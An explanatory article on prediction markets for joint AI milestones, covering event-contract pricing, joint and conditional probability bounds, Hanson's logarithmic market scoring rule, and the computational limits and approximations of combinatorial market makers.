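# Prediction markets on joint AI milestones

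## What a market on joint AI milestones is

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Most contracts concern one event, such as a party winning an election, inflation passing a threshold, or an AI model reaching a stated benchmark score by December. In a market on joint AI milestones, a contract pays only if several events all happen. A typical contract would name two AI developers (companies or laboratories that build AI models) and pay if both reach the same capability by the same date. The milestone is reaching that capability by that date, and the joint event is both developers doing so.

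Only some forecasts about AI come from trading. Kalshi and Polymarket are both real-money exchanges. Kalshi is licensed by the US federal government, and Polymarket's traders pay in cryptocurrency. Manifold runs markets in play money. Metaculus has no trading and combines its users' forecasts. In a survey, a large group of researchers answers the same set of questions, as in the 2016 survey of 352 AI experts that Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits. In an expert panel, a selected group of forecasters gives forecasts repeatedly.

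Real-money prediction exchanges have grown fast. Trading on those registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Little of that money is traded on AI questions. Sports reportedly make up more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), and AI questions share the rest with elections, the weather and the Oscars.

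### Event contracts and their prices

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who doubts the event will happen can buy the opposite contract, "No", which pays $1 if it does not. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* describes how the exchange pairs a user who pays $0.60 for Yes with another who pays $0.40 for No, and whoever is right receives the full $1. Neither can lose more than they paid.

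People commonly read a Yes price of $0.60 as a 60% chance. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) explains that a trader who thinks the event has probability p expects to profit by buying below $p and selling above it. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and pays $0.60 sees a 70% chance of gaining 40 cents and a 30% chance of losing 60 cents, an expected gain of 10 cents per contract. Such purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the two balance.

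It is less obvious what the balancing price measures. The economist Charles Manski asked in 2004 what logical basis there was for calling it a probability at all, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model. Each trader has wealth y and belief q, and values money logarithmically, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. At price π such a trader buys

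y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

contracts, with a negative number meaning a sale. Setting total purchases equal to total sales makes π the average belief, weighted by wealth. Take a trader with $300 who believes 70% and another with $100 who believes 30%. The weighted average is 60%, and at $0.60 the formula has the richer trader buying 125 contracts and the poorer one selling 125. If wealth has nothing to do with belief, the price is the plain average.

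Manski made the much more drastic assumption that traders do not mind risk and stake everything they have on the side they favour. In his model, a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², which at $0.60 means 36% to 84%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat that as an extreme case. They found that when traders are ordinarily cautious and their beliefs are moderately spread, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is smallest in the middle of the range and widens towards $0 and $1. Even then, the price only reflects traders' average belief, and they can all be wrong.

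Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. It matters for joint events because a contract that needs two things to happen can never be worth more than a contract on either one, and so tends to be cheap. A price of 6 cents on three developers all succeeding is probably too high, if combinations behave as ordinary contracts did in the Kalshi data.

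### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. In Polymarket's example, the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller receives 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead displays the price of the last trade, which may be old.

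Every Yes order also appears on the No side, where bids become asks and asks become bids. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a $0.71 bid and a $0.74 ask for Yes appear on the No side as a $0.29 ask and a $0.26 bid. The number of contracts behind a quote matters as much as the quote. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on US inflation in May 2025 where only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was available at the best price of 32 cents, and the next $3,336 worth cost 33 cents a contract. That is only a cent more, but in a thinner market the next offer may be far away or missing.

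An order book only works if someone takes the other side of each trade. Chen and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which traders stay away because there are too few counterparties, which leaves even fewer. An automated market maker solves this with a program that always quotes a price, raising it after each purchase and lowering it after each sale, so even a lone trader can trade at once. The program may lose money to better-informed traders, and the sponsor accepts this loss as a subsidy. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) sets the maximum loss in advance.

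The choice between the two designs matters for joint events. If each of ten developers either reaches a milestone or does not, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and human traders will not keep up-to-date offers open on all of them.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Suppose developer A has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of next year and developer B has a 50% chance. These are marginal probabilities, each taken alone. The joint probability is the chance that both succeed. The conditional probability of B given A is the chance that B succeeds in a world where A has succeeded. One equation connects them:

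P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Two events are independent if learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other. In that case, P(B given A) is 50%, and the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. But events with these marginals need not be independent, and without independence the joint probability can be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Those limits follow from the probabilities of the four possible outcomes. A has a 60% chance of succeeding and B has a 50% chance. If both succeed with probability j, then only A succeeds with probability 60% − j, only B with probability 50% − j, and neither with the remaining probability, j − 10%. None of these can be negative, so j is at most 50% because of the "only B" outcome and at least 10% because of the "neither" outcome.

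| Outcome | Formula | Lowest j | Independent | Highest j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | j | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Only A | 60% − j | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Only B | 50% − j | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Neither | j − 10% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| B's chance given that A succeeds | j / 60% | 17% | 50% | 83% |

For any two events, the joint probability is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that sum is negative, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). Maurice Fréchet derived these limits, now called the Fréchet bounds, in 1935, though the idea was implicit in George Boole's work of 1854. The lower limit drops quickly with more developers. If four developers each have an 80% chance of success, the probability that all four succeed can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and it is 41% if their outcomes are independent.

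Fees and spreads aside, traders can enforce the bounds. Suppose A trades at $0.60, B at $0.50, and a combination contract on both at $0.55. A trader can sell the combination, buy B and keep 5 cents whatever happens, because B pays whenever the combination pays. If the combination costs only $0.05, a trader can buy it together with No on A for $0.40 and No on B for $0.50. The three contracts cost $0.95 and always pay at least $1, since either both developers succeed or at least one fails. No such riskless trade exists when the combination is priced between $0.10 and $0.50, so even perfect prices for A and B leave the joint probability uncertain within that 40-point range.

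### What moves the joint figure

The two ends of the range describe very different industries. At the lowest j, exactly one developer succeeds in 90% of cases. At the highest j, that happens in only 10% of cases, and in the rest both succeed or both fail. A regulator planning for one firm with a dangerous capability would want to know which situation it faces, but it can't learn this from the 60% and 50% prices because they are the same in both.

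Shared causes push j up. If the milestone is harder than people think, everyone misses it. Developers also buy chips from overlapping suppliers, read the same published methods and hire from one another. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing much faster than supply. Such a shortage could slow several developers at once. Ideas spread too. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. One would expect a short lag if an advance at one developer usually meant that others were close, although lag is not a measure of correlation.

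Advantages that only one developer has, such as a secret method or a chip contract its rivals could not get, tend to lower j. Spending on computing power is also growing at different rates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Chip supply can raise or lower j. A factory shutdown that cuts total supply raises j because it hurts every developer, while one developer cornering a fixed supply lowers j because the chips A obtains are unavailable to B. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between milestones.

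### Three questions that sound alike

The questions "Who is first?", "Do both arrive by the date?" and "Do both arrive within N months of each other?" can have different answers for the same history, though all three seem to be about how close a race is.

Suppose A reaches a milestone in March 2027 and B in November 2027. The question of whether A is first resolves Yes, as does the question of whether both reach it by the end of 2027, but the question of whether they reach it within six months of each other resolves No. If A instead reaches it in November 2027 and B in February 2028, A is still first, but the year-end question resolves No and the six-month question resolves Yes.

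Questions about who will be first are the simplest to ask, and Metaculus lists one on who will develop the first artificial general intelligence. Only one developer can be first, so the probabilities for all the candidates, including "nobody", must add up to 100%. A split of 55% to 45% between two developers shows that forecasters are unsure of the order, but not whether they expect a gap of a week or three years.

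The deadline question is the simplest form of the joint event, and the Fréchet bounds apply to it directly. Its weakness is that the date is arbitrary. If B usually trails A by four months, the answer depends heavily on whether A arrives early or late in the year. A question about the gap between arrivals avoids this problem and is closest to what people mean by a close race, but it is harder to write. It cannot resolve to No until N months after the first arrival, and if no developer reaches the milestone, it stays open indefinitely unless the rules set a final date and state how to resolve that case. Deadline prices for A and B cannot replace it because they do not show the order or spacing of two arrivals before the deadline.

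### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome can hardly prove a 30% forecast right or wrong, so people judge forecasters over many questions. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 60% of the events they give a 60% chance will happen. The Brier score grades each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

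Calibration alone takes little skill. If 12 of 20 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.24. A second forecaster answers 90% on ten of the questions, nine of which resolve Yes, and 30% on the other ten, three of which resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.15, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

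The Brier score can take many questions to reveal that a forecaster is misjudging joint events. Suppose the true chance that A and B both succeed is 45%, and a forecaster multiplies the marginal probabilities and answers 30%. The forecaster's expected score is 0.27, against 0.2475 for someone who knows the true chance, so an error of 15 percentage points raises the expected score by only 0.0225 per question. With independent questions all like this one, it would take roughly 175 settled questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck.

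## How one market maker can price every combination of outcomes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed letting one automated market maker price every combination of outcomes. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) described a program that holds a probability for every outcome and lets anyone change any part of that forecast by betting. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explained why the program should use a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Chen and colleagues recount that companies including Inkling and Consensus Point later used Hanson's market scoring rules.

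### One forecast that anyone can change

The Brier score grades forecasts, and a sponsor can use a similar formula to pay for them. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor pays a forecaster a fixed amount plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened and b sets the stakes. Forecasters maximise their expected earnings under this rule by reporting their honest beliefs.

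That works well with one forecaster. With several, the sponsor pays each of them and gets several different forecasts. Hanson describes the research on merging such forecasts as mostly discouraging. An ordinary betting market merges opinions into a single price, but it needs at least two people who want to bet on the same event at the same time.

Hanson's solution was to make forecasters share a single scoring rule. There is one current forecast, and anyone may replace it if they agree to pay the previous forecaster what the rule owes them. In return, the newcomer collects what the rule pays for the new forecast. Someone who moves the probability of an outcome from p to p′ therefore receives, if that outcome happens,

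b × ln(p′ / p)

This is a gain if they raised the probability and a loss if they lowered it. Suppose b is $100 and three people in turn raise the outcome that eventually happens from 25% to 30%, from 30% to 50%, and from 50% to 90%. Their gains add up to 100 × ln(90/25), or $128.09, the same as one person would have earned by moving it from 25% to 90%. What the sponsor pays depends on the first and last forecasts, however many people traded in between.

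### Shares, costs and prices

Traders usually see this mechanism as a shop that sells shares. Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers*, credit Yiling Chen and David Pennock with showing in 2007 how to translate a market scoring rule into a cost function, which tells the market maker what to charge. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the version for Hanson's rule. Let q₁ be the number of shares sold so far that pay $1 if outcome 1 happens, q₂ the number for outcome 2, and so on up to n outcomes. The cost function is

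C(q) = b × ln( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

A trader whose purchase changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i, meaning the cost per share of a very small purchase, is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

These prices always add up to $1. The price of a broader event is the sum of the prices of the outcomes in which it happens, so "both developers reach it" can never cost more than "A reaches it". Because the prices are always consistent, traders cannot make the riskless trades that inconsistent prices allow on an exchange.

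With two developers, A and B, there are four outcomes: both reach the milestone, only A does, only B does, or neither does. Suppose b is $100 and the market opens with no shares sold. A share in each outcome then costs 25 cents, and each developer's probability of reaching the milestone is 50%.

A trader now buys 50 shares of "both reach it". The sum inside the logarithm rises from 4 to exp(0.5) + 3, or about 4.649. The trader pays 100 × ln(4.649/4), or $15.03, which averages about 30 cents a share because the price climbs from 25 cents to 35.5 cents during the purchase. The other three outcomes fall to 21.5 cents each.

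Nobody traded A or B directly, but their prices moved too. A and B each now have a probability of 35.5% + 21.5%, or 57%. The probability of B given A is 35.5% divided by 57%, or 62%. If the two developers were independent, the joint probability would be 57% × 57%, or about 32%. The market's 35.5% is higher, so it now implies that one developer's success makes the other's more likely.

If both developers succeed, the trader collects $50, for a profit of $34.97. Otherwise the trader loses the $15.03. A trader who believes the true chance is 35.5% would stop at 50 shares, because the next one would cost more than they think it is worth. They expect to earn $2.70, and if their estimate is right, the sponsor expects to lose the same amount.

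A trader who doesn't mind risk and will not trade again does best to trade until the prices match their honest beliefs. A trader who expects to return may prefer to hide what they know, or to mislead others first and profit from the correction. Chen and colleagues report that when traders' private information is independent given the true outcome, honesty is still an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it if the others are honest. Two traders who have read the same leaked memo about developer A would not meet that condition.

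### The greatest loss and the choice of b

The most the sponsor can lose in this market is 100 × ln(4), or $138.63. The loss gets close to that only if traders push the correct outcome almost to certainty. To raise "both reach it" from 25% to 99%, traders must buy about 569 shares, which costs them $431.75. If both developers then succeed, the shares pay $569.37, so the sponsor loses $137.62.

With n outcomes and equal starting prices, the sponsor's greatest possible loss is b × ln(n). A sponsor with a fixed budget can therefore choose b by dividing the largest acceptable loss by ln(n), as *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) suggests. For a market on ten developers with 1,024 outcomes, a sponsor willing to lose $10,000 would set b at about $1,443.

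Starting prices need not be equal, and Hanson advises sponsors to open the market at their own beliefs. Suppose the sponsor gives "both reach it" a 10% chance and the other three outcomes 30% each. The worst-case loss grows to 100 × ln(10), or $230.26, because traders might correctly push the price of "both reach it" all the way up from 10%. But even if traders always became certain of the right answer, the sponsor would expect to lose only $131.38 on average, compared with $138.63 from equal prices. A sponsor with a strict budget may still prefer equal prices because their worst-case loss is smaller.

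A larger b makes prices harder to move. At b = $1,000, the same 50 shares cost $12.74 and lift "both reach it" only from 25% to 25.9%, while the market maker's greatest possible loss rises to $1,386.29. Traders can earn more by correcting a wrong price, so they have more reason to find out the truth. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as a measure of a question's importance, and suggests lowering b once key information becomes public and the sponsor no longer has to pay for it.

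### A bet on B given A

Buying "both reach it" is a clumsy way to bet on how the developers are linked. A trader may think B would probably follow A, perhaps because B hires A's former staff, but have no opinion on whether A will succeed. The 50-share purchase still raised A's price from 50% to 57%, and the trader would lose money if A failed.

A conditional bet removes that problem. Starting again from the opening prices, the trader can raise the probability of B given A from 50% to 62%, the same level as before, by paying $28.09 for 50 shares of "both reach it". If both succeed, the trader gains $21.91. If A succeeds and B does not, the trader loses the $28.09. If A fails, the market maker refunds the payment, so nobody gains or loses anything.

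| Market price | Opening | After buying 50 shares of "both" | After the conditional bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 25% | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| Only A | 25% | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Only B | 25% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Neither | 25% | 21.5% | 25% |
| A | 50% | 57.0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 57.0% | 56.1% |
| B given A | 50% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The conditional bet only moves probability between the two outcomes in which A succeeds, so A's price stays at 50%. B's price rises to 56.1% because the bet raises B's probability if A succeeds and leaves it unchanged if A fails.

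Hanson valued this because people know about different things. Someone who understands how B depends on A should be able to correct that part of a forecast covering many linked events without disturbing the parts that others understand better. Hanson proved that a conditional bet under the logarithmic rule has this property, and that it also leaves the conditional probabilities of any further event unchanged. Suppose a third developer, C, tends to copy B. The bet on B given A raises C's price because B is now more likely to succeed. It does not change C's chance if A and B both succeed, if A succeeds and B fails, or if A fails, because the trader expressed no view on those chances.

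Only the logarithmic rule does this when there are at least three outcomes. Under a quadratic rule, the kind used in the Brier score, the same conditional bet would lower A's price from 50% to about 49.3%. The shift is small but unintended, and someone who follows A would have to trade to undo it.

### Why the design suits thin markets

Suppose one engineer knows that B has quietly licensed A's training method, and everyone else knows they have no idea how the two developers are linked. The engineer can offer to buy the combination on an order book, but a sensible trader would suspect that the buyer knows something and decline to sell. Hanson used this kind of case to show that prices in a standard market may fail to reflect what a lone expert knows. Even willing traders have to agree on which contract to trade and when, and news may make an offer outdated before anyone accepts it.

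Hanson also pointed to a deeper problem with unsubsidised markets, where traders can only win what other traders lose. Once rational people have insured themselves against the risks they care about, they should refuse to bet against each other, because a willing opponent may well know more. Real markets do attract plenty of speculation, but Hanson doubted that new markets could count on much more without drawing traders away from existing ones. Informed traders can profit from a subsidised market maker, and the engineer can trade with it at once, even if no one else is trading.

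The program also updates every related price after each bet. At a racetrack, as Chen and colleagues note, a bet on a horse to win does not directly change the odds that it will finish in the top two, though logically it should. Separate AI markets have the same problem. In the two-developer example, suppose good news about A arrives after the 50-share purchase of "both reach it". A second trader then buys 50 shares of "A reaches it" for $31.45, which raises A's price from 57% to 68.6%. B's price rises from 57% to 58.4% without anyone trading it, because the market already links B's success to A's. The price of "both reach it" rises from 35.5% to 42.7%.

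Mistakes spread in the same way. With b at $100, anyone with $15 can raise both developers' prices by seven points, even if they know nothing. If the true chance of joint success is still 25%, that buyer expects to lose $2.53 on the 50 shares, and someone who knows better can expect to earn the same amount by selling 50 shares to the market maker. This correction happens only if such a person notices the error, so in a very thin market a price may reflect only the last trader's opinion.

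### What a joint market costs its sponsor

A joint market on every combination of M yes-or-no events needs no more subsidy than M separate markets on the individual events. The joint market has 2^M outcomes, so with equal starting prices the market maker can lose at most b × ln(2^M), which equals b × M × ln(2). The market maker can lose at most b × ln(2) in a separate LMSR market on one event, so M such markets have the same total maximum loss. At b = $100, the maximum loss is $69.31 for one developer, $138.63 for two, and $693.15 for ten. With ten developers, the joint market prices all 1,024 outcomes.

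The subsidy doesn't get thinner by being spread over more outcomes, either. Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, give a formula for the cost of buying s shares of any event whose current price is p:

cost = b × ln( p × exp(s/b) + 1 − p )

The formula for the cost of a trade does not include the number of outcomes. Buying 50 shares of "A reaches it" at an opening price of 50% costs $28.09 and raises the price to 62.2%, whether the market covers only developer A or A and nine others.

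The ceilings are equal because the answers to the separate questions settle every combination. Anyone who knows which of the ten developers succeeded also knows whether A and B both did, so the market maker never has to pay extra for the combination. But a joint market can cost more in practice than separate ones. Suppose traders discover that A and B will certainly succeed or fail together, and that either outcome is equally likely. In separate markets, both prices stay at 50% and the sponsor pays nothing. In the joint market, traders raise "both" and "neither" from 25% to 50% each, and the sponsor loses $69.31 whichever happens, which is worth paying if the sponsor wants to know how closely developers are linked.

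Running a separate market for each combination costs much more than running one joint market. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) point out in *LOPMM* that the market maker pays for the same information repeatedly, because traders can profit from news about A in every market that includes A. With ten developers and b set at $100, a market for each developer and each pair could lose up to $6,931, ten times as much as the joint market. Adding markets for every larger group would raise the possible loss to about $355,000. Prices in the separate markets could also contradict one another, which cannot happen in the joint market.

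### The cost of adding everything up

Hanson was careful to leave computing out of these sums. Every price has a total over all outcomes in its denominator, and each extra yes-or-no event doubles the number of outcomes. The subsidy grows in a straight line while the list of outcomes explodes:

| Yes-or-no events | Outcomes | Greatest loss at b = $100 | Memory at 8 bytes per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
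| 2 | 4 | $139 | 32 bytes |
| 10 | 1,024 | $693 | 8 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $1,386 | 8 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $2,079 | 9 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | $2,773 | 9 terabytes |
| 63 | 9.2 billion billion | $4,367 | 74 million terabytes |

The last row is Pennock and Xia's example, the US college basketball tournament, with 64 teams and 63 games. In 2003, Hanson put the practical limit at about a billion outcomes, or thirty yes-or-no events. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2012 that existing programs could handle about 20 events. Computers have improved since, but a thousand times the memory makes room for only ten more events.

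Besides setting prices, the market maker has to make sure that traders can pay if they lose. Otherwise, they could collect when they win and go bankrupt when they lose. The simple method is to store what each trader would hold under every outcome and check the worst case before each trade, which requires a list for each trader as long as the list of prices. Demanding cash for every bet would avoid this but tie up far more of the traders' money. For example, someone who holds $10 payable if A succeeds and $10 payable if A fails is certain to receive $10, and should be able to bet with it now.

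A market on one AI milestone fits comfortably within these limits. With ten developers and three deadlines, the first deadline each developer meets can be any of the three, or it can miss them all. That makes four possibilities per developer and about a million outcomes altogether. Adding a second milestone with three deadlines of its own raises the total to about 1.1 trillion. An exchange that wants to combine everything it lists faces far more outcomes. Moshrefi and colleagues counted 191,806 separate markets with trades in one week of Kalshi combination data in September 2026, and no computer could list the outcomes of even a few hundred of them.

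### Why there is no general shortcut

There is very unlikely to be a fast method that finds the total in every case without visiting every outcome, the way a formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without adding them one by one. Chen and colleagues proved in 2008 that computing LMSR prices is "#P-hard" (pronounced "sharp P hard"), even if traders may only bet on pairs of events such as "A and B both reach it".

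The term #P-hard comes from the study of counting problems. The class NP contains puzzles that ask whether a solution exists, such as whether wedding guests can sit so that no enemies share a table, and where a proposed solution is easy to check. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many acceptable seating plans there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Such a method would also solve every puzzle in NP quickly, which computer scientists have failed to do for decades and mostly believe is impossible.

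The proof uses a market maker to count outcomes. Take three developers and two conditions, "A or B succeeds" and "B or C succeeds". There are eight possible outcomes. To count those that satisfy both conditions, a trader buys b × ln(8) shares of each condition, or about 208 shares at b = $100. Each purchase multiplies the term exp(q/b) by 8 for every outcome that satisfies that condition. An outcome's term ends up at 64 if it satisfies both conditions, 8 if it satisfies one, and 1 if it satisfies neither.

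Five outcomes satisfy both conditions, two satisfy one, and one satisfies neither, so the terms add up to 5 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 1, or 337. The buyer can recover that total from the cost function, divide it by 64 to get 5.27, and round down to 5. Rounding down always gives the right count because the purchases are large enough that all the failing outcomes together add less than one successful outcome would. The count is easy to check by hand with three developers, but counting the solutions is #P-hard when there are hundreds of events and conditions. A market maker that could always price these bets quickly would therefore solve a counting problem for which no fast method is known.

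The conditions in this example use "or", but the result also covers "and". Buying shares of "A and B both succeed" has the same effect on prices as selling shares of "A fails or B fails", so a fast way to price one kind of bet would also price the other.

Bets on the order in which developers reach a milestone are also hard to price. Chen and colleagues also studied horse races in which traders bet that one horse will beat another, and found that computing LMSR prices for those bets is #P-hard too. A bet that developer A will reach the milestone before developer B has the same form. Ten developers can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, which a computer can still list, but twenty can finish in more than two billion billion.

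Changing the formula does not help much. Papireddygari and colleagues studied the constant log utility market maker, whose maximum loss stays fixed however many outcomes there are. It avoids the modest growth in subsidy that the LMSR requires, but they proved that its prices are also #P-hard to compute.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and the proof relies on purchases chosen to be hard to price. Real bets may be much easier. If most events are directly linked to only a few others, a program can sometimes use that pattern to compute exact prices for far more than thirty events. Otherwise it has to approximate, and traders who can predict the errors may be able to take the sponsor's money without adding any information.

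## Approximate methods for markets with many linked events

With four milestones for each of ten developers, an exact LMSR would have to track over a trillion outcomes, so the market maker needs a smaller representation. A Bayesian network provides one by leaving out some links between events. Two designs from 2026 use other approximations. ParlayMarket models relationships between events only in pairs, and LOPMM allows some prices to be inconsistent with each other.

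### Storing prices in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events connected by arrows, usually from causes to effects, with a small table of probabilities for each event. For example, a network with arrows from chip supply to developer A's success and developer B's success stores five probabilities. Chips have a 60% chance of being plentiful. If they are, A has an 80% chance of success and B has a 70% chance. If they are not, A has a 30% chance and B has a 20% chance.

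These numbers give A a 60% chance overall and B a 50% chance. The chance that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 36%, compared with 30% if their successes were independent. The network needs five numbers for these three events, while a full distribution needs seven. With chip supply and ten developers, the network needs 21 numbers instead of 2,047.

Suppose a trader raises A's price from 60% to 80%. A's success would be evidence of plentiful chips, so the program raises the probability of plentiful chips from 60% to 70%, which raises B's price from 50% to 55%. B's table stays the same because the trader expressed no view on how B depends on chips. Pennock and Xia proved that a program can make such updates quickly as long as the bet fits the network.

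A bet fits if all its events belong to one clique, a group in which every event has a direct link to every other. Chip supply and A form one clique, and chip supply and B form another. A bet that both A and B succeed does not fit, because the network assumes that A's success is no further evidence about B once the chip supply is known, and the bet would break that assumption. This network therefore cannot store the most important bet for joint milestones. The sponsor can add an arrow from A to B, but linking every pair among ten developers requires the full table again.

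Bets on individual events can also cause problems. If A depends on both chip supply and export rules, a bet on A links those two causes. Pennock and Xia proved that a network can accept bets on each individual event only if any two direct causes of the same event are already linked.

The alternative is to accept a bet that does not fit and store the closest distribution that does. Suppose b is $100 and a trader pays $30.75 for 69.3 shares of "both succeed". The exact price would rise from 36% to 52.9%. The approximation described by Sun and colleagues keeps the correct prices within each clique but loses the new link between A and B, so the market shows 51.1%. The next buyer is then charged 1.8 cents too little for the combination. The sponsor also loses the usual limit on its losses, which depends on traders paying for every price change. Chen and colleagues warn that traders may exploit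 approximation errors to inflict a large or even infinite loss.

Sun and colleagues also found a way to store each trader's holdings in the same cliques, so that the program can find a trader's worst outcome without listing every outcome. In their example, Joe starts with 10 points in every outcome. He raises the probability of one event from 65% to 80%, then raises its probability given another event from 59% to 99%. This leaves him with about 0.7 points in his worst outcome. The program would have stopped him at 99.28%, where he would have had nothing left in that outcome. In *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Sun, Laskey and colleagues (2014) reduced the storage further by recording only the events each trader had bet on.

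The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the largest clique. Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 yes-or-no events. Updates were fast when the largest clique had about 11 events, which requires a table of 2,048 entries, but noticeably slower at about 21 events, which requires two million. In a simulated market on a 37-event network, each trade locked the system for 0.3 seconds. At eight trades a minute, the program rejected about 4% of them because another update was in progress. Such delays would hardly matter in AI markets with a few trades a day.

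A more serious problem is that the designer has to choose which events to link with arrows. If they omit a direct link between A and B, traders who know about it cannot fully reflect it in the prices.

### Removing contradictions between separate markets

Another method runs separate markets and corrects their prices when they contradict one another. Chen and colleagues recount that Hanson suggested running market makers on overlapping groups of events and letting traders make the prices consistent. In 2012, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock described a market maker that corrects the prices itself in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*. Constraint generation means searching for logical rules that the current prices break, instead of checking every possible rule after every trade.

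If the combination costs more than B alone, for example, the program makes the riskless trade itself until the contradiction is gone. This passes some information between markets, but only when their prices are inconsistent. Suppose A is at 60%, B at 50% and the combination at 30%, and bad news lowers A to 40%. The three prices still satisfy the Fréchet bounds, so a program that enforced only those bounds would leave the combination at 30%, even though both events happening together has probably become less likely.

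Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues used this method in a live market on the 2012 elections, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) went further in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, searching for prices that allow no riskless profit at all. They used integer programming, a standard method for searching among yes-or-no choices, and tested their approach on bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament.

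### ParlayMarket and the links between pairs

Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, propose a market maker that learns the links from trades. It stores one number for each event and one for each pair. Ten events have 45 pairs, so it stores 55 numbers, whereas the full distribution needs 1,023. If xᵢ is 1 when event i happens and 0 when it does not, the probability of an outcome is proportional to

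exp( sum of θᵢxᵢ over all events + sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs )

Physicists call this an Ising model. The number θᵢ makes event i more or less likely, and Wᵢⱼ makes events i and j more or less likely to happen together. If every W is zero, the events are independent. In the chip example, A has a 60% chance, B 50%, and both together 36%. To reproduce it, the program would store θ as −0.08 for A and −0.62 for B, and W as 1.02 for the pair.

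Every number starts at zero, which puts A and B at 50% and "both succeed" at 25%. Suppose a trade implies that "both succeed" should be 36%. The program treats the 11-point gap as an error and adjusts all three numbers slightly to reduce it. At the step size used in the simulations, the numbers for A and B rise by about 0.015 and the pair's number by 0.022. This raises the model's probability that both succeed to only 25.8%, so closing the gap takes many such trades. After each trade, the program also records "shadow trades", bookkeeping entries that update prices in related markets where nobody traded.

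The sponsor's expected loss combines a one-time cost of learning the links between events, which grows with the square of the number of events (M), and a further cost for every round of trading. Larger steps reduce the learning cost but raise the cost per round. The widely quoted M² limit therefore applies only to the learning cost, and the total loss can keep growing for as long as people trade.

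An exact LMSR never loses more than b × M × ln(2), which grows only in proportion to M. This contradicts Rana and colleagues' argument that no market maker can avoid a learning cost of order M² when all the pairs may be linked in unknown ways. The extra subsidy is better understood as payment for avoiding the exact computation. Even with this subsidy, computing prices from the stored numbers is difficult in large markets. For clusters of 73 to 135 basketball events, Rana and colleagues used an approximation called loopy belief propagation, which does not guarantee that all prices are consistent.

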